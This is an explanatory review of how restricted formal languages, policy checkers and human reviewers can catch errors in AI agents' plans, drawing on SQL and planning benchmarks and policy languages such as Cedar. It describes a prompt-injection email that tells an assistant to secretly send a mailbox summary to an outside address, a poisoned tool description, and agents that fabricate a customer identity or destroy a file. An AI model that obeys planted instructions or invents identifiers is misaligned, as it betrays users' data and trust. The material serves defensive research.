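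A score of 90% on Spider 2.0 doesn't mean that a business could trust nine queries out of ten. XLANG Lab has published the expected answers so that teams can test their own systems, which also lets teams tune their systems to those answers. The answer key has had serious problems too.

### Errors in the answer keys

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited the questions and reference queries of two text-to-SQL benchmarks in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. An agent built on OpenAI's o3 tested each reference query against its database and flagged suspicious ones, and two people then judged each flagged case independently. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official selection from BIRD, and in 76 of the 121 examples with public reference queries (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow, the version on the leaderboard.

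These rates include ambiguous questions and unstated rules about output format, so they don't mean that over half the reference queries return wrong numbers. Jin and colleagues audited a version of Spider 2.0 that predates the October 2025 update to its reference queries, so the 62.8% can't simply be applied to 2026 scores.

Other audits have found similar problems. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a 15-day review of BIRD's development set, in which the largest group of faulty examples needed changes only to the SQL. *GBV-SQL* (2025) reports 245 errors in the original Spider development set, including reference queries that fail because of stray spaces in the data.

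To see how much this distorts scores, Jin and colleagues corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD examples, 48 of which needed changes, and retested 16 systems. One called CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while another fell from 56% to 52%. Of the 26 CHESS answers that changed from wrong to right, 12 changed because the researchers had corrected only the reference query. For the other 14, they had also clarified the question or its accompanying notes. Part of the gain therefore came from clearer questions, which real users won't necessarily provide.

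The audits also suggest that people writing formal programs make mistakes that reviewers miss. BIRD's creators had annotators work independently and experts review the results. The Spider 2.0 team corrected 45% of its examples in a first round of validation and another 5% in a second. Many errors still remained in both benchmarks.

In about 15% of the Mini-Dev examples, the query contradicts the question in a way a reader could notice without opening the database. For instance, some questions ask for values strictly between two limits, but the query includes the limits. In about 31%, the error comes from misunderstanding the data or its layout. One database spreads an event's budget over several rows, and the queries fail to add them up. A reviewer who sees only the question and the query is unlikely to catch this. Controlled studies of people reviewing SQL are more direct evidence, because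 annotating a benchmark is different from approving an agent's actions. But the people who made these benchmarks had more time and expertise than most users will.

### Translating goals into planning languages

Planning languages are closer to what agents do, because their programs lead to actions. The standard one is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file lists the possible actions, with the conditions each requires and the changes it makes. A problem file lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. Separate software, called a planner, then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If the language model writes the wrong goal, the planner will search for a way to reach that goal instead of the one the person meant.

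The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of translation the bottleneck for safe agents, and cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations were semantically correct. The figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) and are for models from that year. GPT-4o scored 24.8% without examples, and Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2% after extra training on the task.

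Planetarium was an important step because it checks whether the model's problem file means the same thing as a reference file. The same goal can have many correct descriptions, since some facts follow from others and a problem file may leave them out. Zuo and colleagues' software turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, fills in the facts the goal implies, and looks for a one-to-one match between the objects in the two files. Many of GPT-4o's failures came from giving objects type labels, as other versions of the same domains do, although the domain file in its prompt had no types.

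Newer models do far better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested three on about 60 Planetarium tasks each, both without examples and with one worked example. The models could revise their answers up to twice after feedback from automatic checks.

| Model | A planner found a plan | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Zuo and colleagues, 2024) | 94% | 25% |
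| GPT-4.1 mini | 65–83% | 27–42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93–98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

The two strongest models were almost as accurate before any revision, at 93% to 98%. The samples differ from those of 2024, and Planetarium has been public since then, so some of its problems may be in the models' training data. Even so, the survey's range is badly out of date as a description of what models can do on this benchmark.

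It is less clear how well they handle richer problems. Rosa and colleagues also tested PDDL 2.1, which adds durations, quantities such as fuel, and an objective to minimize or maximize. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 passed all the automatic checks on 93% to 100% of these problems but matched the reference on only 7% to 25%. The match had to be exact apart from object names, so a faithful program could fail it. The true rate of faithful translation could be anywhere between the match rate and the pass rate.

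One of the automatic checks was a language model critic that compared the program with the description, but its verdict doesn't establish whether the two match either. When the researchers judged 24 outputs by hand, they agreed with the critic on only 13, and three of the 12 programs it had accepted were unfaithful. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 mini as the critic, and a stronger model might well do better.

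Planetarium's descriptions come from templates and are close to the structure of PDDL, which makes them easier to translate than ordinary speech. Balyo and colleagues came closer to real use by asking employees of their company to write 90 goals for video games and standard planning domains. People who had never used PDDL or seen the domain files wrote most of the goals. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the available operations. The six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly.

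Most of each model's errors were in deciding whether to write a program at all. Each model wrote a goal for two to four of the 45 requests that the language couldn't express, and refused up to three of the 45 that the language could express. An earlier prompt produced many more goals for inexpressible requests. The researchers reduced the number by listing reasons why a goal might be inexpressible and giving the model a fixed phrase for declining.

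### Requests with more than one right program

Some errors will remain however good the models become, because the request itself doesn't determine the program. Suppose that 70% of the people who say "my meetings with Priya" mean one-to-one meetings and 30% mean every meeting that Priya attends. A parser with only the sentence to go on can be right at most 70% of the time. In the notation that Liang used, with a request x, a context c and a program z, the highest accuracy that any parser can reach on a request is

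max over z of P(z | x, c)

A better model can get closer to this ceiling, but only more information can raise it. That information might come from the context, such as the fact that the user has never cancelled a project review before, or from asking the user.

Ambiguity is common even in requests that people wrote for a test. Jin and colleagues found an ambiguous question or an unspecified output format in 78 of the 498 Mini-Dev examples. One asks for a doctor's diagnosis from a medical database in which two tables have a column called "Diagnosis". Another asks which driver was slowest on the third lap of the French Grand Prix, without saying which year's race. To make it clear, the researchers had to reword the question to cover any year in the race's history and ask for the driver's identification number, details that few people would think to include unprompted.

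When a request is ambiguous, a system can guess, ask or show alternatives. Rosa and colleagues prompt their model to guess by taking the most literal reading when a description leaves something open. Balyo and colleagues prompt theirs to decline an ambiguous goal and explain the problem in two or three sentences. Guessing is reasonable for a database question that the user can ask again. An agent that cancels meetings needs more caution, but most everyday requests leave something open, and an agent that declined them all would be useless.

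A restricted language can help a system decide when a question is worth asking. The first line of the Priya program only looks up meetings, so the system could run it once with `only_with` and once with `attended_by`, then compare the results. If there are no group meetings that week, the two lists are the same and the system doesn't need to ask. If the week includes the project review, the lists differ by that one meeting, and the system can ask about it by name. This works only for readings that the model has written down. A system can also ask whenever the model's confidence falls below some threshold.

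Letting a person choose among several candidate programs can correct many translation mistakes. Shin and colleagues' calendar parser ranked the right program first 82% of the time and in its top five 98% of the time. They had in mind annotators who would pick the correct program from a list, which would reach 98% accuracy only if the annotators could tell the programs apart.

*BIRD-INTERACT* tests whether models can resolve ambiguity through conversation. Its 600 tasks include ambiguous requests, and a simulated user answers the model's questions. In one setting, the model must decide when to ask the user and when to check the database. The tasks include changing and deleting records as well as looking them up, so they resemble agents' work more closely than most SQL benchmarks do. However, the simulated user's intention is fixed in advance, while a real user may not have thought about the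 project review until the assistant mentions it.

### Wrong programs that run

A program that misstates what the user meant is harder to catch than one with a syntax error, because it usually runs and returns something plausible. When GPT-4o wrote planning problems in 2024, about three quarters of those that a planner could solve were not the intended problems, and the planner could not detect the mismatch.

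Wrong SQL can be just as hard to spot. The reference query for the French Grand Prix question sorts lap times as text, which puts "11:00" before "2:00" because 1 comes before 2. The query gave the right answer on BIRD's data, and Jin and colleagues exposed the error only by adding an invented driver with an eleven-minute lap. They had to change the data in six of their 100 examples to stop wrong queries from passing as right. In four Spider 2.0 examples, the reference query covers a range of dates but stops at the start of the last day, so it leaves out almost a full day of records and still returns an ordinary-looking total.

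The `attended_by` program would also run without errors. If the assistant reports that it cancelled three meetings, a user who remembers only two with Priya may suspect a mistake. If it reports only that it has finished, nothing will seem wrong to the user, and because the program specifies `notify_none`, the calendar won't notify the people invited to the project review that it was cancelled.

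## What can a machine check in a restricted language that it cannot check in general code?

If a language is small enough, a checker can determine for every program, before it runs, whether it will finish, what effects it could have and where private data could end up. A checker for general code can do this for many programs but never for all. Even in a small language, a checker can't tell that `attended_by` is the wrong word, because the program contains no record of what the user wanted. How much checking helps therefore depends on which properties someone has specified for it to check.

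### Rice's theorem

The difference comes from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. He proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program in a general language, whether the program has a given property of behavior, such as "never uploads the address book". The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it concerns what programs do rather than how they are written.

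A two-line program shows why:

```python
long_computation()
upload(address_book)
```

If the computation uploads nothing itself, the program uploads the address book when the computation finishes and uploads nothing when it runs forever. A checker that was always right about uploads could therefore tell which computations finish. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every computation.

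The theorem doesn't make any particular program impossible to analyze. The Python script that cancels the meetings with Priya loops once over a finite list, and ordinary tools could work out everything it does. But a checker for all of Python has to reject some harmless programs, let some harmful ones through or sometimes give no answer. Some Python features also make checking harder in practice. Reflection, for example, lets a running program look up its own parts by name. `getattr(mail, "se" + "nd")` fetches the function that sends mail, and a scan for `mail.send` would miss it. Importing a library can also hide effects, since it may run code that appears nowhere in the script.

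### What a smaller language makes checkable

The calendar language has no loops, reflection or imports. A three-line program runs three operations, so it will finish as long as the calendar and mail services respond. A checker can list the program's possible effects line by line. Written with `only_with`, the Priya program can cancel meetings between two dates that only Priya and the user attend, and it can send Priya one email with a fixed text. If the interpreter and the services work as documented, it can do nothing else, whatever the calendar contains.

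A language can keep some loops and still guarantee that every program finishes. Repeating an operation for each item in a finite list is safe, because the list ends. The designer has to leave out loops that continue until some condition becomes true, because that may never happen.

Data-flow analysis traces where each value in a program comes from and where it could go. This is trivial in the calendar language, because the text of an email must be written out in quotation marks in the program, so nothing the program looks up can get into it. If emails could include details of meetings, a checker would have to trace them from the lookup to the email. That is still easy when a program is a short list of steps with named results.

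But the analysis covers only what happens during the run. If the model read the calendar before writing the program, it could have copied a private detail into a quoted string, which the checker would treat as ordinary text. The protection therefore depends heavily on what the model has already read when it writes the program.

### A plan written before the mail arrives

Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* builds its design around this point. In the main example, a user asks an agent to fetch and summarize some emails. One email claims that, for legal compliance, the assistant must send a summary of the mailbox to an outside address and not mention doing so. An agent that works call by call reads this and sends the summary.

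In Meijer's design, before anything runs, the model writes a workflow with three steps: fetch the emails, summarize them and return the summary. The steps are already fixed when the malicious email arrives, and none of them sends mail.

An attacker can still influence the model before it plans, by writing in the fetching tool's description that every summary has to go to an outside address. A dishonest user might ask for the same thing. The model could then write a workflow with an extra step that sends the summary out. Meijer's defense is a rule that nothing from a given source, here the fetching tool, may reach a given sink, here the body of an email to an address outside the company. The checker traces the emails into the summary and the summary into the body of the outgoing message, then compares the address with the company's domain. It finds a forbidden path and rejects the workflow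 before any email is fetched.

Meijer suggests using CodeQL or Semgrep for this, which already find such paths in ordinary code. In a large Python program, though, these tools have to approximate, because a value can pass through a library or a function that the program chooses as it runs. When every step of a workflow names its inputs and its result, a checker can follow all the paths.

The rule is harder to apply if the workflow looks up the recipient during the run, as it would when replying to whoever wrote last, because the checker has no address to compare in advance. It must either reject the workflow or wait until the address is known, and Meijer expects real systems to combine checks before and during the run. The summarizing step is another weak point, since it may call a language model that reads the malicious email. The email can't add a step to the workflow, but it could make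 the model omit a message from the summary or invent one. For this step Meijer relies on conventional guardrails, which filter what a model reads and writes but don't prove anything about it.

### Deleting two text files

Source-to-sink rules restrict where data can go. To check that a program does what was requested, a verifier needs a precondition for each operation, which must be true before it runs, and a postcondition, which will be true afterwards. The verifier then tries to prove that the program's operations together bring about the postcondition of the whole request.

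In Meijer's deletion example, the user names `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the model writes `delete_file("*.txt")`. Suppose the folder also contains `notes.txt`. The obvious specifications are:

- **Tool:** after `delete_file(pattern)`, no file that matches the pattern exists.
- **Request:** after the run, neither `foo.txt` nor `bar.txt` exists.

Both names match `*.txt`, so the proof succeeds. The program is correct by these specifications, but the user still loses `notes.txt`. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 as the frame problem, which arises because specifying what changes does not specify what stays the same.

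Meijer's remedy is to add a frame condition to the tool, which says that files that don't match the pattern stay as they were. According to the article, the `*.txt` program then fails verification. But this condition alone doesn't make it fail. `notes.txt` does match the pattern, so the new condition does not protect it, and the request still demands only that two files be absent. The proof goes through exactly as before. To make it fail, the specification of the request needs a frame condition of its own:

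- **Request, added:** every file other than `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` exists after the run if and only if it existed before.

The verifier now has to prove that `notes.txt` survives, while the tool's postcondition says that it is gone.

The condition on the tool is still necessary, because without it the verifier would reject the correct program, which deletes `foo.txt` and then `bar.txt`. If the tool's specification doesn't include what a deletion leaves unchanged, the verifier cannot rule out that deleting `bar.txt` also removes `notes.txt` or restores `foo.txt`.

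| Where the frame condition stands | `delete_file("*.txt")` | Two separate deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | passes | fails |
| On the tool only | passes | passes |
| On the request only | fails | fails |
| On both | fails | passes |

A programmer can write the tool's conditions once and take time to test them. The request's conditions are different for every request, so a language model will usually have to write them. If it misunderstands the user, it may put the same mistake into both the program and the specification, and the proof will still succeed. For the Priya request, a specification that requires the program to remove only one-to-one meetings and keep every other event would expose the mistake of using `attended_by`. But whoever writes that specification must first decide what "meetings with Priya" means, which is the decision that a program with `attended_by` gets wrong. A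 person could review the specification instead of the program, if people can read specifications.

Designers can at least make the frame condition automatic, so that anything a request does not name must stay the same. This is much easier in a restricted language, because the designer has a complete list of what programs can change.

### Programs that come with a proof

In a 2026 talk described by AI Engineer, Meijer went further and argued for checking the computation that produces an answer. The talk opens with an accident in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran a command that blanked one of Meijer's source files. An agent can do such damage and still return an acceptable answer, so a check on the answer comes too late.

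If the model returns an opaque function to run later, someone could stop it before it runs but couldn't examine its code. Meijer therefore has the model return its program as a data structure that a checker can inspect piece by piece, together with a proof that the program obeys a given rule. An interpreter runs the program only if the checker accepts the proof. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, which researchers developed in the 1990s.

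The write-up's example is a plan that reads a file and reports its length, with a proof that the plan never deletes anything. What the plan does after reading could depend on the file's contents, which nobody knows beforehand, so the proof has to show that the plan deletes nothing, whatever the file contains. Testing the plan on a few files could not establish that.

A checker can accept only programs that come with a valid proof, even though Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that decides every case unaided. This approach could in principle work for Python too, but proofs about Python programs are much harder to write because they have to account for everything the language allows, whereas a proof about a program in a small language can follow it line by line.

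Companies also have rules that apply to many plans. In another talk, *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026) proposes automatically checking plans against business rules written as Horn clauses, which have the form "if all of these conditions hold, then this follows". An SMT solver would do the checking. This is a program that takes a set of logical and arithmetic conditions and looks for values that satisfy them all, or for a proof that no such values exist.

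### Policies that apply to every request

Two existing policy languages show how much the choice of language affects what a solver can do. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduce a language whose rules have three working parts. A trigger names an event, a predicate tests a condition and an enforcement says what happens if the condition holds. This rule makes the agent ask before it sends money outside the family:

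```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The other ways to enforce a rule are to stop the agent, carry out a predetermined action, or have the language model reconsider. In household robot tasks, hand-written rules eliminated hazardous outcomes in all ten categories of danger, including breakage, which had occurred in 79% of those tasks without rules. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, the rules prevented every traffic violation.

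The results for agents that write Python are less clear. The rules flagged 333 (79%) of the 422 programs that an agent tried to run after receiving risky instructions. The rate rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. On inspection, the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless. They had also written the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so the rules could well perform worse on other risks.

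OpenAI's o1 then wrote rules from a tenth of the cases. These rules detected 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases, but some covered only the sensitive files named in the examples. For the household robot, 96% of the actions that o1's rules stopped were hazardous, but the rules stopped only 71% of all hazardous actions. One rule banned all pouring, which stopped the robot from watering a houseplant.

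In AgentSpec, by Wang and colleagues, a predicate such as `is_to_family_member` is a Python function. Users can therefore test for almost anything, but each predicate brings general code into the policy language. No solver can determine in general whether two AgentSpec rules conflict, because the answer depends on what arbitrary Python code does.

Policies in Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services, permit or forbid actions under stated conditions. An action is forbidden unless a policy permits it, and a policy that forbids an action overrides any that permit it. Cedar has no general loops, and evaluating a policy has no side effects. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Cedar* how these limits allow an exact translation of policies into formulas for an SMT solver. To compare two versions of a policy, the solver either finds a request that one version allows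 and the other refuses, or proves that there is none. In tests on three sample applications, translating and solving took 75 milliseconds on average.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example of an error that a human reviewer could easily make. A policy lets an agent give a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless they include limited editions. Somebody changes the exception to "unless they include limited editions and the order exceeds 200 items". The added condition narrows the exception and so widens the permission, although it looks like a new restriction. An order for 73 limited-edition items did not qualify for the discount before the change, but now it does. The solver detects that the new version is more permissive. It can also find policies that can never allow anything, such as one that requires a customer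 to be both "Gold" and "Platinum".

Some restricted languages are still too expressive for this kind of analysis. Programs in Datalog, a logic-based query language, always finish, but no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether the two are equivalent. Cutler and colleagues point out that this would make it difficult to build an analyzer for Rego, a popular policy language based on Datalog.

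Cedar's software can also check policies against a list of the tools and arguments that exist, which catches wrong names. Meijer's article, for instance, calls its mail tool `fetch_mail` in one place and `fetch_email` in another. In a working system, a rule that used the wrong name would never apply, and the mistake might go unnoticed.

AWS made Cedar policies for agents' tool calls generally available on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). A Cedar policy applies to one call at a time and keeps no record of earlier calls, so it can cap a refund at $500 but cannot by itself require the agent to look up the order first. *Sapien* (2026) describes a language for policies that specify permitted sequences of calls. These policies can also carry values from one step to the next, for example to require that the agent refunds the same order it looked up.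 A call goes ahead only if the sequence so far, including that call, could be the beginning of a permitted sequence.

### Python in a sandbox

A builder might object that none of this requires the agent to use a special language. The agent could write Python in a sandbox with no file or network access and only three functions, which look up meetings, cancel them and email people in the address book. At worst, this code can misuse those three functions, just as a calendar program can. The builder keeps loops, conditions and arithmetic, and the model writes in a language it knows well.

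A working sandbox limits a program's possible effects as firmly as a grammar does, and it works equally well on code that nobody can follow. The main advantage of a restricted language over a sandbox is that it lets a checker determine more about a particular program before it runs.

The sandbox sets the same limit for every program, which can call any of the three functions any number of times with any permitted arguments. That limit allows a program to email everyone in the address book. A checker can narrow the Priya program's possible actions to a single email to Priya. It might manage the same for a simple Python script, but the next script may not be simple.

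A sandbox also stops a forbidden call only when the program reaches it, after earlier calls have taken effect. Suppose the company forbids agents from emailing outsiders, and Priya works for another firm. The Python script would cancel the meetings and then fail to send the explanation. A checker that has the whole plan would reject it before any meetings were cancelled.

Some plans break a rule only through a combination of steps. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, imagines a system with a budget of $100,000 in which one agent may spend $45,000 and another $60,000. Each payment is within the budget, but together they exceed it by $5,000. A check that considers each payment separately will approve both. If both are in one plan, a checker can add them up before any money moves. But a sandbox could also keep a running total and refuse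 the later payment. Sterling's solution is similar, in that a central component checks each proposed change against the state of the whole system before approving it. This would also work for agents that write Python.

Leaks are harder to catch at run time. A script might email an outsider the word "Lunch?" only if the user's inbox mentions a merger. An outsider who knew about the script could learn of the merger from the message's arrival, but a monitor that tracks copies of private text would find nothing, because the message contains no private data. A checker with the whole program can establish that sending the message depends on private mail, and the calendar language cannot express such a script.

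Advance checking also misses facts that emerge only during the run. The line `cancel m notify_none` might cancel two meetings or twenty, so a limit of five would need a run-time check in either design. Advance and run-time checks therefore work best together.

One compromise is to accept only Python programs that avoid imports, reflection and open-ended loops. This gives the checker most of what it needs, but the result is a restricted language with Python's syntax. Quasar, a research language for agents, takes roughly this approach.

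### Harm that passes every check

An agent can still do harm with the operations a restricted language allows, such as by cancelling the wrong meetings. A policy can limit this harm but can't rule it out.

Free text is a larger gap. The grammar requires the body of an email to be in quotation marks but does not restrict the words inside them. The text could insult Priya, state something false or reveal a salary mentioned earlier in the conversation. If the recipient is another agent, the text could also be an instruction. A checker can establish who will receive a message, but nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmless message. Sapien's policies can include conditions in ordinary language, such as whether a message is appropriate, and a language model judges whether they hold. That may well work most of the time, but the model's judgment has none of the guarantees of the rest of the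 policy.

The safety rules for a machine to check may not exist yet. MedAgentBench, a test of agents that work with medical records, came without a safety policy, so one research team had GPT-5.2 draft one, expanded it to 88 rules through a hazard analysis and wrote checks by hand for 23 of them. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, later had another language model translate the policy into Cedar, a restricted language for writing policies. This produced checks for more of the 88 rules than the earlier team had covered by hand.

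They then applied the Cedar rules to recordings of agents at work. Agents using the benchmark's standard tools on ordinary tasks had tried to change a medical record in 89 runs, and the rules blocked all 89. The rules were strict, but a clinic could not use an agent that never updates a record. Two of the rules that applied most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before any change. The recorded agents had worked without such a policy, so they had little reason to do either. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy their rules enforced, but did not test whether an agent could work under them.

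A badly written rule causes trouble even if the enforcement is flawless, because the system will enforce that rule too. Sterling proves that the central component always preserves the rules it is given, but explicitly leaves out the case of a rule that fails to capture the real-world policy.

### Safe actions and finished tasks

Blocking unsafe actions is also of limited use if the agent cannot find a safe way to finish. The most relevant evidence comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which used τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers under written procedures. The researchers ran 165 tasks three times with each combination of two small models and three designs. In the simplest design, the model's tool calls ran immediately. The second added a planning step and a verifier that could reject a call up to three times. The strictest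 also gave the verifier the written policy.

With GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the calls that broke the rules. Yet the agents rarely finished a task both correctly and without a violation:

| Model and domain | No verifier: all successes | No verifier: safe successes | Verifier with policy: all successes | Verifier with policy: safe successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
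| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues attribute the low rate of safe success to agents finding other unsafe routes after a block. But the table shows that safe success was just as rare or rarer without a verifier, which suggests that blocking failed to solve the problem but did not cause it. Blocking also did little to stop agents from finishing. Runs in which the verifier rejected something but no other errors occurred succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs without rejections or errors. The more obvious drawback was that designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

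Most of the violations in retail were invented identifiers. In one run without a verifier, the customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postal code 12345. The search returned an account, and the agent used it to complete the task. Sah and colleagues' verifier might well have allowed this search, because its instructions were to approve any tool that searches for a user. If so, the policy missed the most common kind of violation, which would explain how a verifier could intercept 94% of the bad calls it was looking for while almost all of the agents' successes remained unsafe.

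The verifier was also a language model reading rules in English, so the result does not test formal checking. A formal check could have caught the invented customer by requiring every identifier to come from the user's messages or the result of an earlier call. Sah and colleagues recommend a similar check. In a restricted language, this requirement would be an ordinary data-flow rule. It would stop the agent from using a false identity, but would not help it persuade a reluctant customer to give a real one.

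Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as very low because it rests on one study. The study's models, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, are also far weaker than the best agents of late 2026. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tests much newer models on a related skill, establishing the necessary facts before taking a consequential action. Its deterministic scoring counts an action as supported only if the agent has established every required fact beforehand. The best of ten combinations of model and agent software, Claude-5 in Claude Code, fully succeeded in only 67.2% of cases, though the two benchmarks are too different for a direct comparison. A checker could enforce the same rule before execution if each action in a plan had to name the earlier steps that establish the facts it requires.

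## Can people find errors by reading the representation?

If `attended_by` is the wrong word, a person has to notice it. In experiments with robot rules, smart-home automations and database queries, people missed or failed to fix many errors in formal programs, even short ones, and even after a tutorial. These results cast doubt on what advocates of restricted languages tend to assume, which is that people can find errors because the programs are short and every word has an exact meaning. The experiments did not include general code, though, and Python might be even harder to review.

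### Judging a robot's rules

The most direct tests use signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about what must happen over time. In this notation, F means that something must happen at some point in an interval, and G means that it must hold throughout. Suppose a robot on a grid has to reach a goal within 30 steps and loses if it comes within one space of an opponent. Someone might give it these rules:

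```
F[0,30]  (robot is at the goal)
G[0,30]  (distance to the opponent > 0)
```

A robot that obeys both rules will reach the goal and stay off the opponent's square. But it may pass right beside the opponent and lose, because the second rule should have required a distance greater than 1.

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 adults rule sets of this kind for a game of capture the flag. For each of 30 rule sets, participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could obey the rules. They first answered practice questions with feedback, and they earned money for each correct answer. Each rule set had only 17 to 49 symbols.

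Mean accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Siu and colleagues do not give a chance level, but random guessing among three answers would average 33%. Half of the rule sets were valid, so a participant who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%, slightly above the actual mean.

Participants judged rule sets "valid" more often than not, both when the rule sets were valid and when they allowed the robot to lose. The effect was large in both cases. This is the worse direction to err in for an oversight point because it produces false approvals.

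Participants who rated themselves more familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems, tended to score slightly higher (rank correlation 0.28). But the 13 who called themselves familiar were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful, so a system could not have found the bad approvals by asking reviewers how sure they were.

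Participants saw some rule sets as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no detectable difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that say people can interpret temporal logic. None of the papers had tested this claim on anyone but their authors.

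In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people judge rule sets more accurately by making them work through examples. Using the simpler game described above, 55 participants each judged ten rule sets "valid" or "invalid", so chance was 50%. A control group answered without drawing anything. Two other groups had to draw three routes that obeyed the rules and won before they could answer "valid", or one that obeyed the rules and lost before they could answer "invalid". For one of these two groups, software rejected any route that broke the rules.

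Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The control group scored 62%, the group that drew routes without feedback 66% and the group with feedback 67%. All three did better than chance. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people took, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. These averages leave out eight participants who gave up. The rise from 45% to 65% since the earlier study isn't evidence of progress, because the later study offered two answers instead of three, which made a correct guess more likely. The later study also found no significant effect of expertise and no significant difference between valid and invalid rule sets, so the 2023 findings on both are uncertain.

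In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes participants drew broke the rules they were supposed to follow. When a rule set was invalid, participants who got the answer wrong were more likely to have drawn routes that followed the rules than those who got it right. Those who got it wrong apparently understood the rules well enough to find three winning routes, and concluded that every route would win. Some of those who answered correctly had rejected the rule set because of a losing route that the rules did not allow.

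Temporal logic is harder to judge than the calendar language because a set of temporal rules describes every route a robot may take, whereas the Priya program is a list of steps that run once. The two studies are therefore better evidence about reviewing policies, which also have to hold for many different runs, than about reviewing programs that run once. Checking an airline's formal rules clause by clause, as people do in Soteria, is much closer to these experiments than approving a single cancellation.

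### Everyday words with exact meanings

Trigger-action rules, the kind that IFTTT made popular, are the nearest thing to a tiny formal language for people who don't program. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, used rules with three parts. One participant wrote this:

```
IF     the clock turns 11 pm
WHILE  the gate is closed
THEN   arm the central alarm
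```

IF introduces an event, WHILE introduces a state that must hold when the event occurs, and only THEN introduces an action. The participant believed that the rule would also close the gate, but if the gate is open at 11 pm, the rule does nothing and the alarm stays unarmed.

Thirty people spent a total of 84 hours correcting faulty rules in a simulated smart home. A tutorial had taught all of them that IF refers to an event. Ten of them worked without help on five tasks each. In 21 of these 50 sessions they misunderstood IF, WHILE or THEN, and they failed the task in all 21. Some thought that a rule beginning "IF brightness goes below level 3" would apply for as long as it stayed dark, but it applies only at the moment the reading drops. Others added "WHILE the clock is 10pm" to an existing rule, expecting the rule to run at ten o'clock as well, which almost disabled it.

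In an earlier experiment, Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues asked 153 people to predict what prewritten rules would do (*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, 2019). Half of the rules contained a bug from one of ten classes. For most classes, the bug made people less likely to predict the rule's behavior correctly, although these are the cases a reviewer needs to catch.

Better wording and explanation may help people find errors. Zancanaro and colleagues (2022) found some evidence that people are better at spotting wrong rules after an explicit description of how the system evaluates rules. Their second, observational study suggests that "when" and "while" help people tell events from states. Designers of a new language for agents can choose words that make such distinctions clear, and test them on users before the language is widely used.

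Wording that sounds natural can also mislead. In *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, McCall, Zeng and colleagues (2023) had smart-home users fill in policy templates, including "__ and __ should [always/never] occur together". The goal was to keep the windows closed when it rains. A correct policy is that "window open" and "raining" should never occur together, and 89% of those who chose "never" wrote the policy correctly. Most chose "always", which cannot express the goal, because a policy that closed windows and rain should always occur together also requires rain whenever the windows are closed. McCall and colleagues think people read the template as "if it rains, the windows are closed", which was the goal.

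The other 20 participants in the debugging study, split into two groups, had a role more like that of an agent's reviewer. They chose among corrected rules that software proposed. They solved more tasks than the unaided group but misread rules far more often, in 28 of 50 sessions in one group and 18 of 50 in the other, compared with one of 50 in the unaided group. They read "office" as "outside", "above" as "below" or "open" as "close". Zhang and colleagues suspect that people are more likely to misread rules they didn't write, though these participants may also have had more unfamiliar text to read. In 10 of the 100 sessions, they rejected every correct proposal. One participant rejected a correct rule because she thought its extra WHILE condition would make it run more often.

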